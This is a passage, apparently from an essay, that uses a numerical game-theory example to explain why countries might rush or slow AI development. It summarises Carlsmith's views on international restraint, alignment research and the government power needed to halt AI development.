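Whether a country should rush then depends on how it values the outcomes. Suppose it values extinction at 0, a world its rival leads at 0.4, a shared world at 0.7, and a world it leads at 1. If the rival goes slowly, going slowly too is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, while rushing is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the rival rushes, going slowly is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while rushing too, with an equal chance of winning, is worth 0.33. Each country therefore does best by copying the other, and both can go slowly if each trusts the other to do so.

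The result depends on the numbers, since the country would rush whatever its rival did if it valued a shared world at less than about 0.56. Carlsmith acknowledges that it would also rush if its leaders did not believe in the danger. He adds that stopping AI internationally could concentrate power in a few hands, give authoritarian governments an advantage, or build up a stock of unused progress that later arrives all at once. He also supports continued work on alignment, and rejects the view that safety researchers should give it up to campaign for a slowdown.

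A car's brakes both stop it and make higher speeds reasonable, while in AI these functions are separate. Alignment can make a model useful enough to release sooner, but it does not give anyone the power to halt the next one. That power would require laws, inspections, international agreements and control over the supply of advanced chips. The American government showed that it could stop a domestic company within days when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. It has no comparable power over developers in other countries, which is why Carlsmith considers international restraint the hardest part of the problem.
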